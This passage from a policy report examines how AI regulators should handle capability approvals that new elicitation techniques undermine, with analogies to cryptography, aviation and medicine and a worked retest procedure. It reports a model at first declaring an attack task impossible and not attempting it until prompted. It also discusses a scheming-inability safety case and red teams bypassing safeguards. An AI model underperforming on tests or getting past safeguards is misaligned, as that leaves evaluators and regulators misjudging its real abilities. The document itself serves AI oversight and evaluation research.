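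OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is the most explicit about elicitation. It describes any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities. Testers are to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable misuser could achieve. OpenAI also promises to follow changes in elicitation techniques and "reassess as needed", which clearly covers a new technique used on an unchanged model. But OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed, and the framework sets no criteria or deadline for it.

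*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside study from December 2025, assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low overall scores, from 8% to 35%. The unexplained "safety buffer" mentioned earlier was one reason for a low mark on elicitation. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that tests carefully but describes its methods vaguely would also score badly.

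Company policies still matter legally because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and the RAISE Act will require the same. If a company promises to reassess its models after specific events, a state can enforce the promise. This may also discourage companies from making precise promises, since a promise to reassess "as needed" is much harder to break than a promise to reassess "within 30 days".

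### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training and count it afterwards. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, and New York now covers the same models. Using compute as a first filter saves regulators from examining thousands of small models.

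It works badly as a signal that an assessment has gone out of date. Suppose a rule requires retesting when the training compute behind a model has risen fourfold since the last test:

$$\frac{C_{\text{now}}}{C_{\text{tested}}} \ge 4$$

A prompt or scaffold uses no training compute, so the ratio stays at 1 however much the model improves. Chain-of-thought prompting improved PaLM about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have, but it would not have triggered the rule. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original training compute raises the ratio only to 1.01.

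Measuring effective compute helps only partly. A company could count a technique's compute-equivalent gain, in which case a ninefold gain would exceed a fourfold trigger. But someone has to find the technique and measure its effect first, and by then the company already has evidence that the old assessment is wrong. This is presumably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind supplemented their compute triggers with a time limit, which applies even if no one has noticed a new technique.

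Thresholds based on training compute can also miss a capable model from the start, because training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, developers could match a model that took $10^{26}$ operations with about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ a year later. The newer model would be just as capable, but it would not count as a frontier model in California.

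This has probably begun to happen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

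If California counts operations the same way as Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under its law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer and need a framework if it had trained even one larger model. But the law would not require transparency reports for the smaller models. Anthropic publishes safety documentation for its models anyway, so little disclosure would be lost for now. More would be lost with a developer that disclosed only what the law required.

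The EU is better protected against this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on the model's capabilities. It has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

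Regulators also depend on developers to tell them how much computation they used to train a model. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Someone relying on those estimates could wrongly believe that a law covered a model.

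## How do regulators of medicines, aircraft and cryptography treat what is learned after approval?

Regulators in other fields had to deal with outdated approvals long before AI. After approval, a medicine can turn out to cause heart attacks, or a flight computer can turn out to have a fault. Cryptography is the closest match to elicitation, because an encryption method can become unsafe without changing if somebody finds a better attack.

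### How cryptographers measure a safety margin

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves the algorithms that federal agencies use to encrypt data and sign it digitally. Nobody has proved most of these algorithms secure. People trust them because skilled attackers have tried for years to break them and failed. The same kind of evidence supports claims that an AI model cannot do something.

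Cryptographers can at least put a number on that trust. If the cheapest known attack takes $W$ operations, the algorithm's security strength in bits is

$$s = \log_2 W$$

so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a NIST draft, give the current federal minimum as 112 bits. NIST has long planned to raise it to 128 bits at the start of 2031, which would multiply an attacker's work by $2^{16}$, or about 65,000. They don't think 112 bits is about to become insecure. The higher minimum is a margin against better attacks and faster computers. The draft relaxes the plan for older signature methods, since agencies will have to replace those with quantum-resistant ones anyway and one migration is easier than two.

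Cryptographers also measure a margin by attacking weakened versions of a cipher. AES-128, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds. Researchers have found attacks on a 7-round version, though these take far too much computation to carry out. The remaining three rounds are the margin. An attack on 8 rounds would show that the margin had shrunk, probably long before anyone could read a real message.

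A time horizon is the nearest AI equivalent of a strength in bits. But a strength in bits reflects the best attack anyone has published, while a time horizon usually reflects what one team of testers managed to elicit.

### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature method meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of its search for new signature standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

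In June Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one in a project that took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not a lattice expert and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

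For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of operations needed to recover the secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations per second, the old attack would take about 585 years and the new one less than five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to restore their original strength, which would remove many of the reasons to choose HAWK. The designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published, according to Encryption Consulting. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal.

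The designers withdrew HAWK because it had lost much of its security margin, although nobody could break the larger versions in practice. Withdrawing it was also easy, since no product depended on it. NIST publishes candidates early so that people can attack them before anyone uses them. Two years of expert review missed a weakness in HAWK that a new kind of attacker then found. Frontier AI models get much less time. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations.

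The same project also produced an elicitation gap. Anthropic asked Mythos to improve on the best attacks on weakened AES, and the model at first responded that improvement was impossible and made no attempt. An evaluator who stopped there would have recorded that the model couldn't do it. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need "a good amount of prompting", and the model rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas. After further encouragement and about a billion output tokens, it had an attack on 7-round AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still completely impractical.

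Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. They could check the HAWK attack much more easily by running it. A regulator who receives a report of a new elicitation technique could also check it more easily if testers can run it on a proxy task.

### Retiring an algorithm by stages

When an algorithm weakens, NIST usually retires it on a published schedule. It did this with SHA-1, a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures are safe only if nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint. In March 2006 NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 family instead after 2010. Researchers first produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017, about six years after that deadline.

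SHA-1 still had other uses. In 2022, NIST cited "increasingly severe" attacks and announced that by 31 December 2030 it would end the uses that protect new data. The full retirement will have taken more than 24 years.

Barker and Roginsky define four levels of approval, so NIST doesn't have to choose between full approval and a ban:

| Status | What it allows | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
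| Acceptable | Normal use | AES encryption |
| Deprecated | Use, if the owner of the data accepts some risk | SHA-1 until the end of 2030 |
| Disallowed | No use for the stated purpose | Encrypting with Triple DES, an older cipher |
| Legacy use | Only reading or checking data that already has protection | Decrypting old Triple DES files |

Retiring an encryption algorithm can't protect encrypted data that someone has already copied. NIST warns in its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) that an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages and read them if a better attack appears later. Restricting an AI model has the same limitation, because users keep whatever help the model has already given them.

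Agencies can retire an algorithm only if they have another one to use, and SHA-2 already existed when NIST issued its 2006 notice. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends building systems so that operators can replace a weakened algorithm without stopping work, since these transitions are usually slow, costly and disruptive. Businesses could prepare similarly for the loss of an AI model by designing products that can switch to another one. This would have reduced the disruption for customers who lost Claude Fable 5 for two and a half weeks.

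### Certificates that expire

A product that uses approved algorithms also needs its own approval. The hardware or software that does the encrypting is called a cryptographic module. An accredited laboratory tests it against the FIPS 140 standard, then NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and certify a particular version. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US agencies must treat data encrypted with an uncertified module as unencrypted.

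A certificate normally stays on the active list for five years, under a policy that took effect in February 2017 (NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*). It then moves to a "historical" list, even if nobody has found a flaw. Agencies should not put a historical module in a new system, but they can keep using it in an existing one if they decide the risk is acceptable (NIST's *Validated Modules*).

Certificates can also become historical because researchers learn something about an algorithm or because the standard changes, even if the product hasn't changed. NIST's *Certificate #6*, for an encryption card, is historical because NIST no longer approves Skipjack, one of the card's algorithms. In September 2026, all remaining certificates under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to the historical list. The number of active modules listed by NIST fell from over 1,000 in April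 to 771 by late November, probably mostly because of the change of standard.

If someone finds a flaw in a certified module, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* sets out what happens next:

1. NIST, the Canadian centre and the testing laboratory investigate the flaw and its effect on the certificate.
2. NIST and the Canadian centre decide whether to revoke the certificate, add a caveat to it or leave it alone.
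3. They may tell the body that accredits the laboratory that its testing fell short.

Agencies must stop using a module if its certificate is revoked. But a vendor who reports a problem and proposes a date for fixing it may keep the certificate active until then. This gives vendors a reason to report flaws early. An AI developer who expected to lose an approval immediately would have a reason not to disclose a new elicitation technique.

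NIST used a faster process in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used software that could let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory. NIST aimed to stop certifying new cryptographic modules with the bug and to let vendors quickly patch and recertify existing ones.

AI regulators could copy the expiry date, because it leads to a review even when nobody has noticed a problem. But five years would be much too long. If cyber time horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February, they would grow about 7,000-fold in that time.

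The historical list is a poor model for controlling the misuse of AI. An agency that keeps using an old encryption module has good reason to judge the risk carefully, because its own data is at stake. Someone who uses an AI model to attack other people doesn't bear that risk, and would willingly keep using a version whose approval had expired.

### Repairing every aircraft of a type

Aviation authorities approve a design, and airlines may then fly thousands of aircraft built to it. If a dangerous fault appears later, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that covers every affected aircraft of that type. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, even if none of those has failed yet.

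A directive lists the affected aircraft and parts, states what the operator must do and sets a deadline. For a slow-growing crack, the operator might have months or a set number of flights to act. A more urgent fault might have to be repaired before the next flight.

In late 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched nose down without a pilot command and briefly lost some altitude, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*. Airbus traced the problem to a computer that helps control pitch, and warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive. The FAA issued its own the same day and sent it to all known US owners and operators of the affected models (FAA (2026)).

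Operators had to replace or modify the computer. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) gives the deadline for the most urgent group as the next flight after 29 November. Airlines could still fly an aircraft to a repair base first, according to an Airbus bulletin described in Hepher's *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows* (2025).

About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, but the authorities did not ground all A320s, and those with a sound computer kept flying. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that newer aircraft needed only a software change, which essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

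This worked because a repair was ready. But no approved repair existed when the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes, and the aircraft could not return to service in the United States until November 2020.

The authorities acted on the A320 first and refined the order later. The FAA's directive had been in effect for more than a month when the agency published it in the Federal Register in January 2026 and invited comments. EASA later replaced its own directive with one that kept the repair requirement but updated the definition of an affected computer. A regulator could likewise restrict an AI model within hours on limited evidence, as long as its order specified the problem and the fix. The order against Fable 5 specified neither, so Anthropic had no criterion to meet.

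In some ways AI models are easier to repair than aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, without bringing 6,000 machines to a workshop. Models with publicly available weights are much harder to repair. Each aircraft has a registered owner who can receive a directive and wants the aircraft to be safe, but nobody has a list of the people who downloaded a model, and some of them may want the dangerous ability.

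Aviation authorities can also compare the risk from a fault with a numerical standard. For large airliners, the usual target is no more than about one failure that could destroy the aircraft per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate such rates from component tests and past flight records. The chance that someone will use an AI model for a serious attack cannot be estimated this way, because it depends on what people choose to do and there are too few past cases.

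Another difference is that the A320's problem came from a change in the aircraft's software, so the manufacturer could fix it by restoring a version that had worked. If outsiders invent a scaffold that makes an AI model dangerous, the model itself hasn't changed, so the developer has no earlier version to restore. It would have to add a safeguard, limit access or replace the model with a weaker one.

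### Watching a medicine after approval

Trials before approval can miss rare side effects. Suppose 3,000 people take a new medicine in trials and it seriously harms 1 person in 10,000. The chance that none of the 3,000 suffers this harm is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000} \approx 0.74$$

so the trials would probably miss it. If a million people then took the medicine, about 100 would suffer the harm.

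Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, a practice called post-market surveillance. In the United States, companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Medical device makers have similar duties to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports help regulators spot possible problems but can't show how common a problem is, because many cases go unreported and patients may have fallen ill for other reasons.

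If reports suggest a serious risk from a medicine, the FDA can require the company to run a study. It can also tell the company that the label needs a new warning. The company then has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees, and the FDA can order the change if they can't agree. In more serious cases, the FDA can withdraw approval, normally after offering the company a hearing, though companies often remove the product themselves.

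The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went through several of these stages. The FDA approved it in May 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, another painkiller. Rofecoxib's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might have protected people's hearts. In April 2002, information about the heart risk was added to rofecoxib's label.

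A longer trial then compared rofecoxib with a placebo. Of 1,287 people taking the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, as did 26 of 1,299 people taking the placebo. The difference became apparent only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

A trial of a few months could have missed this risk, just as a test with a small token budget can miss what a model does with a larger one. Regulators also faced a version of the baseline problem in AI tests. The comparison with naproxen left two possible explanations for the extra heart attacks, and a placebo-controlled trial was needed to tell which was right.

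Medicines have much more specific uses than AI models. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, so researchers know which patients to study. (Doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, and surveillance catches some of the resulting harm.) A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and a later technique can apply it to a task nobody considered during approval.

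Waiting for reports of harm is also more dangerous with AI. Rofecoxib's risk became clear through dozens of cases in a trial, but a regulator can't wait for dozens of biological attacks before deciding that a model is dangerous. Surveillance of AI models therefore has to include finding new elicitation techniques and testing them before anyone uses them to cause harm. Incident reports are still useful for less severe, more common problems.

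Label changes would help some users of AI but would not prevent misuse. A hospital can stop using a model for important decisions if it learns that the model is less reliable than previously assessed. Someone planning an attack would ignore the warning, or might learn from it that the model can help with the attack.

### Approving a device's changes in advance

The FDA has a different arrangement for medical devices that use AI, under which it can approve planned changes in advance. A company normally needs a new authorisation before making a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which companies may want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes that the company can then make without another application.

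Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep the same intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans from two brands of scanner, and wants to add a third. Its plan could require a test on 1,000 scans not used in training. The new version would have to find at least 92% of strokes, wrongly flag no more than 12% of healthy people, and do no worse on the original scanners. If it passed, the company could release it and update the instructions, but otherwise the company would have to keep the old version.

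AI developers could use this approach for changes they make themselves. Before raising a model's token limit or adding a tool, a developer could run tests already agreed with the regulator, knowing in advance which results would require a new approval. A general-purpose model would need a separate set of tests for each serious danger, whereas the stroke software has only one job to check.

The approach doesn't work as well for elicitation techniques that other people discover. A device maker can hold back an update until it passes the tests, but an AI developer can't stop someone from publishing a new scaffold. And no one can describe a technique before it has been discovered. The developer and regulator could still agree beforehand on how quickly to test a new technique and what to do if it raises a model's score above a threshold.

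## How should a regulator treat an existing assessment when a new technique appears?

When someone publishes a better way to use an approved model, a regulator has five main options. It can leave the approval in force, wait for it to expire, reopen it after certain events, review the company instead of its individual models, or base approval on safeguards instead of the model's inability to do harm. Most detailed proposals combine several of these.

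### Leaving the approval in force

Hardly anyone argues that an approval should survive every later finding. Anthropic came closest in June 2026, when it argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, especially when other models can do the same things. OpenAI's proposal for overseeing frontier AI is similar in that its evaluator couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

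The best argument for this position is that customers need to be able to rely on a model, and most new techniques change little. Abrupt withdrawals may also make developers less willing to be tested. After the Fable 5 order, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any developer would now want to work with the government.

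But a permanent approval rewards weak testing. A developer that allowed 2.5 million tokens in testing and measured a short time horizon would keep its approval forever, while a more careful competitor might never get one. The argument about other models also fails if every company can use it. If ten companies sell equally capable models, each can point to the other nine, and the regulator can never act against any of them.

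### Expiry dates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests time limits as one way to prevent reliance on audit findings after their assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legally requiring companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models they offer to customers. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally that AI governance needs ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests.

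As with cryptographic modules, an expiry date ends an approval even if nobody has noticed a problem, or someone has noticed and kept quiet. But an approval can stay in force after a new technique has undermined it. If approvals last six months and techniques appear at random times, this delay averages three months. Halving the approval period halves the delay but doubles the number of tests.

Renewal can also become a formality if the developer just reruns last year's test with last year's scaffold, so the renewal test has to use current techniques.

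### Defined triggers

Brundage and colleagues also suggest "live certification", in which the auditor records the conditions behind a finding, and a material change in any of them flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government examiners visit each large developer regularly, and that an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination.

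Written triggers are faster than expiry dates. They are also more predictable than the US government's actions in 2026, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls a shift towards "ad hoc government control". Developers can read the triggers in advance and plan for them.

The hard part is deciding how big a change has to be. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this yet, and they warn auditors against overreacting. Suppose that outside researchers try 50 useless scaffolds on a model, and each has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" improvement by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is

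$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

A published result should trigger a quick check, but the regulator should open a full review only after an independent tester has reproduced the gain on tasks that the technique's inventors didn't use.

Triggers for reassessment also depend on someone looking for new techniques. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a law which applies only to models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties. They are discussing which companies a law should cover, but a developer that could lose an approval by finding a better scaffold has the same reason not to look for one.

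### Reviewing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as entities, as US law regulates banks. They point out that a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se".

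Their argument applies well to elicitation, because so much of a system's ability comes from scaffolds and test-time compute. They also describe a risk that approving models one at a time would miss. A company might have one model that is a capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each could pass its own test, and a scaffold could then combine them.

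METR has tried a voluntary version. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and a regulator would not want to give them that control.

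Company review is much less useful for deciding quickly what to do about a particular model. A company with excellent procedures can still be selling a model that a new scaffold has pushed over a threshold, and somebody has to test that model to find out. The review also can't cover a customer who builds the scaffold.

A spending threshold does protect small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering only developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. ARI would cover companies that have spent $100 million on training in a year and trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations. Under any such limit, a small company could release a model that becomes dangerous with a good scaffold without any review. This gap seems acceptable for now because the most capable models are still expensive to develop, but it will grow as training gets cheaper.

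### Relying on safeguards

A regulator who expects inability claims to fail can ask for a different argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, assume from the start that a model could help someone do serious harm. They then show how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk low:

1. A red team tries to get the protected model to answer a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.
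2. Experts estimate how long a novice would need to cause the harm with and without the model, and how long such people would be willing to keep trying.
3. The developer combines these figures to estimate how much harm the model adds.

The red team keeps working after release, using new jailbreaks from social media and black markets, so the estimate changes as attackers improve. The developer also has to allow for its own reaction time. If $R(t)$ is the estimated risk at time $t$, $d$ is the time needed to fix a problem and $R_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable risk, then

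$$R(t + d) \le R_{\max}$$

Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder value for $d$. In an extreme case, the developer would restrict access before the risk reached the limit. A company that can fix problems in a day can safely operate closer to the limit than one that needs six months.

This is the best basis for approving models near or above a capability threshold. But a new scaffold can undermine it, because step 2 depends on how much the model helps. Suppose a novice will give up after 10 weeks. The attack takes 8 weeks with an unprotected model, and getting around the safeguards adds 4, so the novice gives up before completing the 12 weeks needed. If a new scaffold cuts the 8 weeks to 5, the total falls to 9 weeks and the attack succeeds, even though the safeguards work as well as before. Safeguards can also fail suddenly, and they block legitimate work, as users of Fable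 5 found.

For a model far below the threshold, a finding that it lacks the capability is probably enough if the finding has an expiry date and a few triggers for reassessment, and heavy safeguards would be wasteful. Near the threshold, regulators should base approval mainly on safeguards that the developer keeps testing. Reviewing the company is a good way to check whether it looks for new techniques, since no test of a model can show that.

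### Stating what an approval assumes

All of these designs work better if the approval says what it takes for granted. Barnett and Thiergart made this the centre of *Declare and Justify*, another of their 2024 papers. They propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind an evaluation and defend each one. For tests of an existing model, the main assumptions are:

- The developer has identified all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
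- Anyone who could do the dangerous task would also succeed at the stand-in task, so failure at the stand-in is informative.
- The testers elicited the model's abilities adequately.

Barnett and Thiergart would require a developer to halt if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if it couldn't justify the assumptions. They also think developers can't currently justify many of those assumptions well. Taken literally, then, the proposal would stop a lot of AI development now, which is a serious objection for anyone who doesn't already favour a pause.

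The declarations would still help if the penalty for a weak one were milder, such as a wider margin or a shorter approval. They also make it clear what a new technique has disproved. If $E$ is a low test score and $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the three assumptions, the argument for inability has the form

$$E \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the model can't do it}$$

A better scaffold can show that $A_3$ was false. The conclusion then loses its support but may still be true, because the model might fail the dangerous task even with the new scaffold. A regulator should therefore usually respond to a broken assumption with a retest, and suspend only if there is also some evidence of danger.

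A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It is a fuller version of the same idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case in other industries as a "through-life document", kept from early development until the system is retired. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes linking companies' safety policies to their safety cases, so that each informs changes to the other.

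Current practice is far from this, as an outside review of one safety case shows. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the company for publishing the case and calls it unusually explicit. Yet the six reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

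The case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind did not tie that limit to any measurable condition. The reviewers recommend stating which events require a new evaluation, how information from actual use will be collected, and under what conditions the case no longer holds. They write that without these, even a good safety case "degrades silently".

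### What to write down

A later tester needs enough detail to repeat the original test and then change one thing. *STREAM*, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, covers how developers describe their evaluations, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to recent model reports. A regulator also needs the reasoning that connects the result to the approval. The entries below are for an invented model with a six-month approval and use the 8-hour cyber threshold and the safety margins from earlier examples.

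| Item | Entry for the invented model | What it lets a later tester check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact weights and settings, with a helpful-only copy kept for retests | Whether users still get the model that passed |
| Scaffold | A simple agent, with its code on file | Whether the old score can be reproduced |
| Tools and access | Command line, Python and web search; users can't prefill answers | Whether the new technique needs something users don't have |
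| Token budget | 50 million per attempt, five attempts per task | Whether the gain comes only from more tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only training; customers can't fine-tune | Whether customers have gained a new way to change the model |
| Assumed user | One person with little hacking experience and $30,000 | Who could now operate the technique |
| Safeguards | Filters on hacking requests, with the red team's results | Whether the public product is weaker than the bare model |
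| Result and margin | 1 hour 15 minutes, with a margin of 5.6 for six months | How much of the margin the gain uses up |
| Reopening condition | An independent result too high to qualify for the months remaining | Whether the approval needs a full review |

The assumed user matches the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The first row may become harder to fill in. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that future models may keep learning while in use, so their weights would change constantly. The regulator would then have to record how the model learns and retest copies of it periodically.

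### A worked case

Four months into this approval, a researcher publishes a new scaffold. It runs 20 copies of a model that share notes, and it has more than doubled the score of another company's model on a set of hacking tasks.

The scaffold can be used on the model as deployed because it needs only an ordinary paid account, but the gain may not carry over because the published result came from a different model. If the scaffold had depended on prefilling, which the developer does not offer, the regulator could have added a note to the record and told the developer to ask for a retest before offering that feature.

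**Who could afford and operate it?** Each attempt uses 200 million tokens. UK AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each, so an attempt would cost about $40, and the assumed user could afford 750 of them. The code is public and easy to install, so the user could also run it. If adapting the code had taken a skilled engineer weeks, the user couldn't have run it yet, but the regulator would need to check again soon in case someone packaged it for beginners.

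In the retest, testers run the scaffold on 80 new tasks with five attempts each, which costs about $16,000 in computation. They do this once with the helpful-only copy, which reaches a horizon of 5 hours, and once with the public product and its filters, which reaches 1 hour.

Five hours is below the 8-hour threshold but four times the approved result. The approval had allowed for a gain of 2.4 in six months, plus a factor of 2.3 for measurement error. With two months left, and the same assumption that horizons double every 4.7 months, the highest result that still qualifies is

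$$\frac{8}{2^{2/4.7} \times 2.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ hours}$$

or about 2 hours 35 minutes. The underlying model no longer qualifies on the ground that it is unable to do harm.

The testers should also look at which tasks the model has newly solved. Naptime's developers, for example, saw large gains but were not convinced that models were ready to change security work. If the gains are all on textbook exercises and none are on steps that real attackers find difficult, a note on the record may be enough, even though the score is higher.

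**Which response fits?** In this case the added tasks are realistic, so the answer depends on both results.

| Underlying model | Public product | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 35 min or less | 2 h 35 min or less | A note on the record |
| Above 2 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min or less | Approval continues on the strength of the safeguards, and a red team attacks them |
| Above 2 h 35 min | Between 2 h 35 min and 8 hours | New safeguards within a month, with limits on heavy use until then |
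| Above 8 hours | Above 8 hours | Access for vetted users only, or suspension if the developer can't vet them |

The invented model falls in the second row. Its customers see no change, but the developer can no longer rely on one of its two arguments and must now defend the remaining one. The red team matters because the product's 1-hour score also depends on elicitation, and somebody may find a way past the filters.

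ARI suggests a stricter approach, which is to halt deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A widely used model could then be suspended because of a weak objection. Temporary limits, such as a cap on how many copies a new account can run at once, would stop this scaffold with much less disruption to everyone else.

Suspension should have its own time limit. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic similarly suggests temporary measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

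To prevent abuse, another of Anthropic's optional limits would let the agency act only if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant danger. The agency could not act on its own view of a model's risk. If a government tester discovered a dangerous scaffold, the agency would have to wait for someone else to confirm the danger, unless the law counted the government as an independent evaluator.

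### When one technique affects many models

The researcher's scaffold works with any company's model, so it puts every similar approval in doubt at once. Chain-of-thought prompting and larger token budgets had similarly broad effects. If the regulator oversees 30 models, running both versions of the retest on all of them would cost about $960,000 in computing, or about $11.5 million a year if one such technique appeared every month. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Staff time would add much more to the cost, so the regulator has to choose what to test first.

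The order in which a regulator retests models should depend on what the new technique does. If it raises capability, the regulator should start with models it approved because they seemed unable to do harm. Models already rated as dangerous can wait a little, because nobody was relying on their inability to do harm. If the technique defeats filters, the most capable models should come first.

For a technique that raises capability, a simple rule would be:

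1. Retest one approved model from each major developer, because the gain can differ a lot between model families.
2. For every other model, divide the threshold by its approved score to get the gain it would need to reach the threshold.
3. Retest the models whose required gain is less than the largest gain seen so far multiplied by the allowance for error. Start with the smallest required gain, and take models without tested safeguards before the rest.
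4. Leave the others until their approvals expire.

If the largest gain in the first step is fivefold, the cut-off is $5 \times 2.3 = 11.5$. A model approved at 1 hour 15 minutes needs a 6.4-fold gain to reach the 8-hour threshold, which is below the cut-off, so it goes in the queue. A model approved at 10 minutes needs a 48-fold gain and can wait. At this threshold, the rule covers every model with an approved horizon above about 42 minutes.

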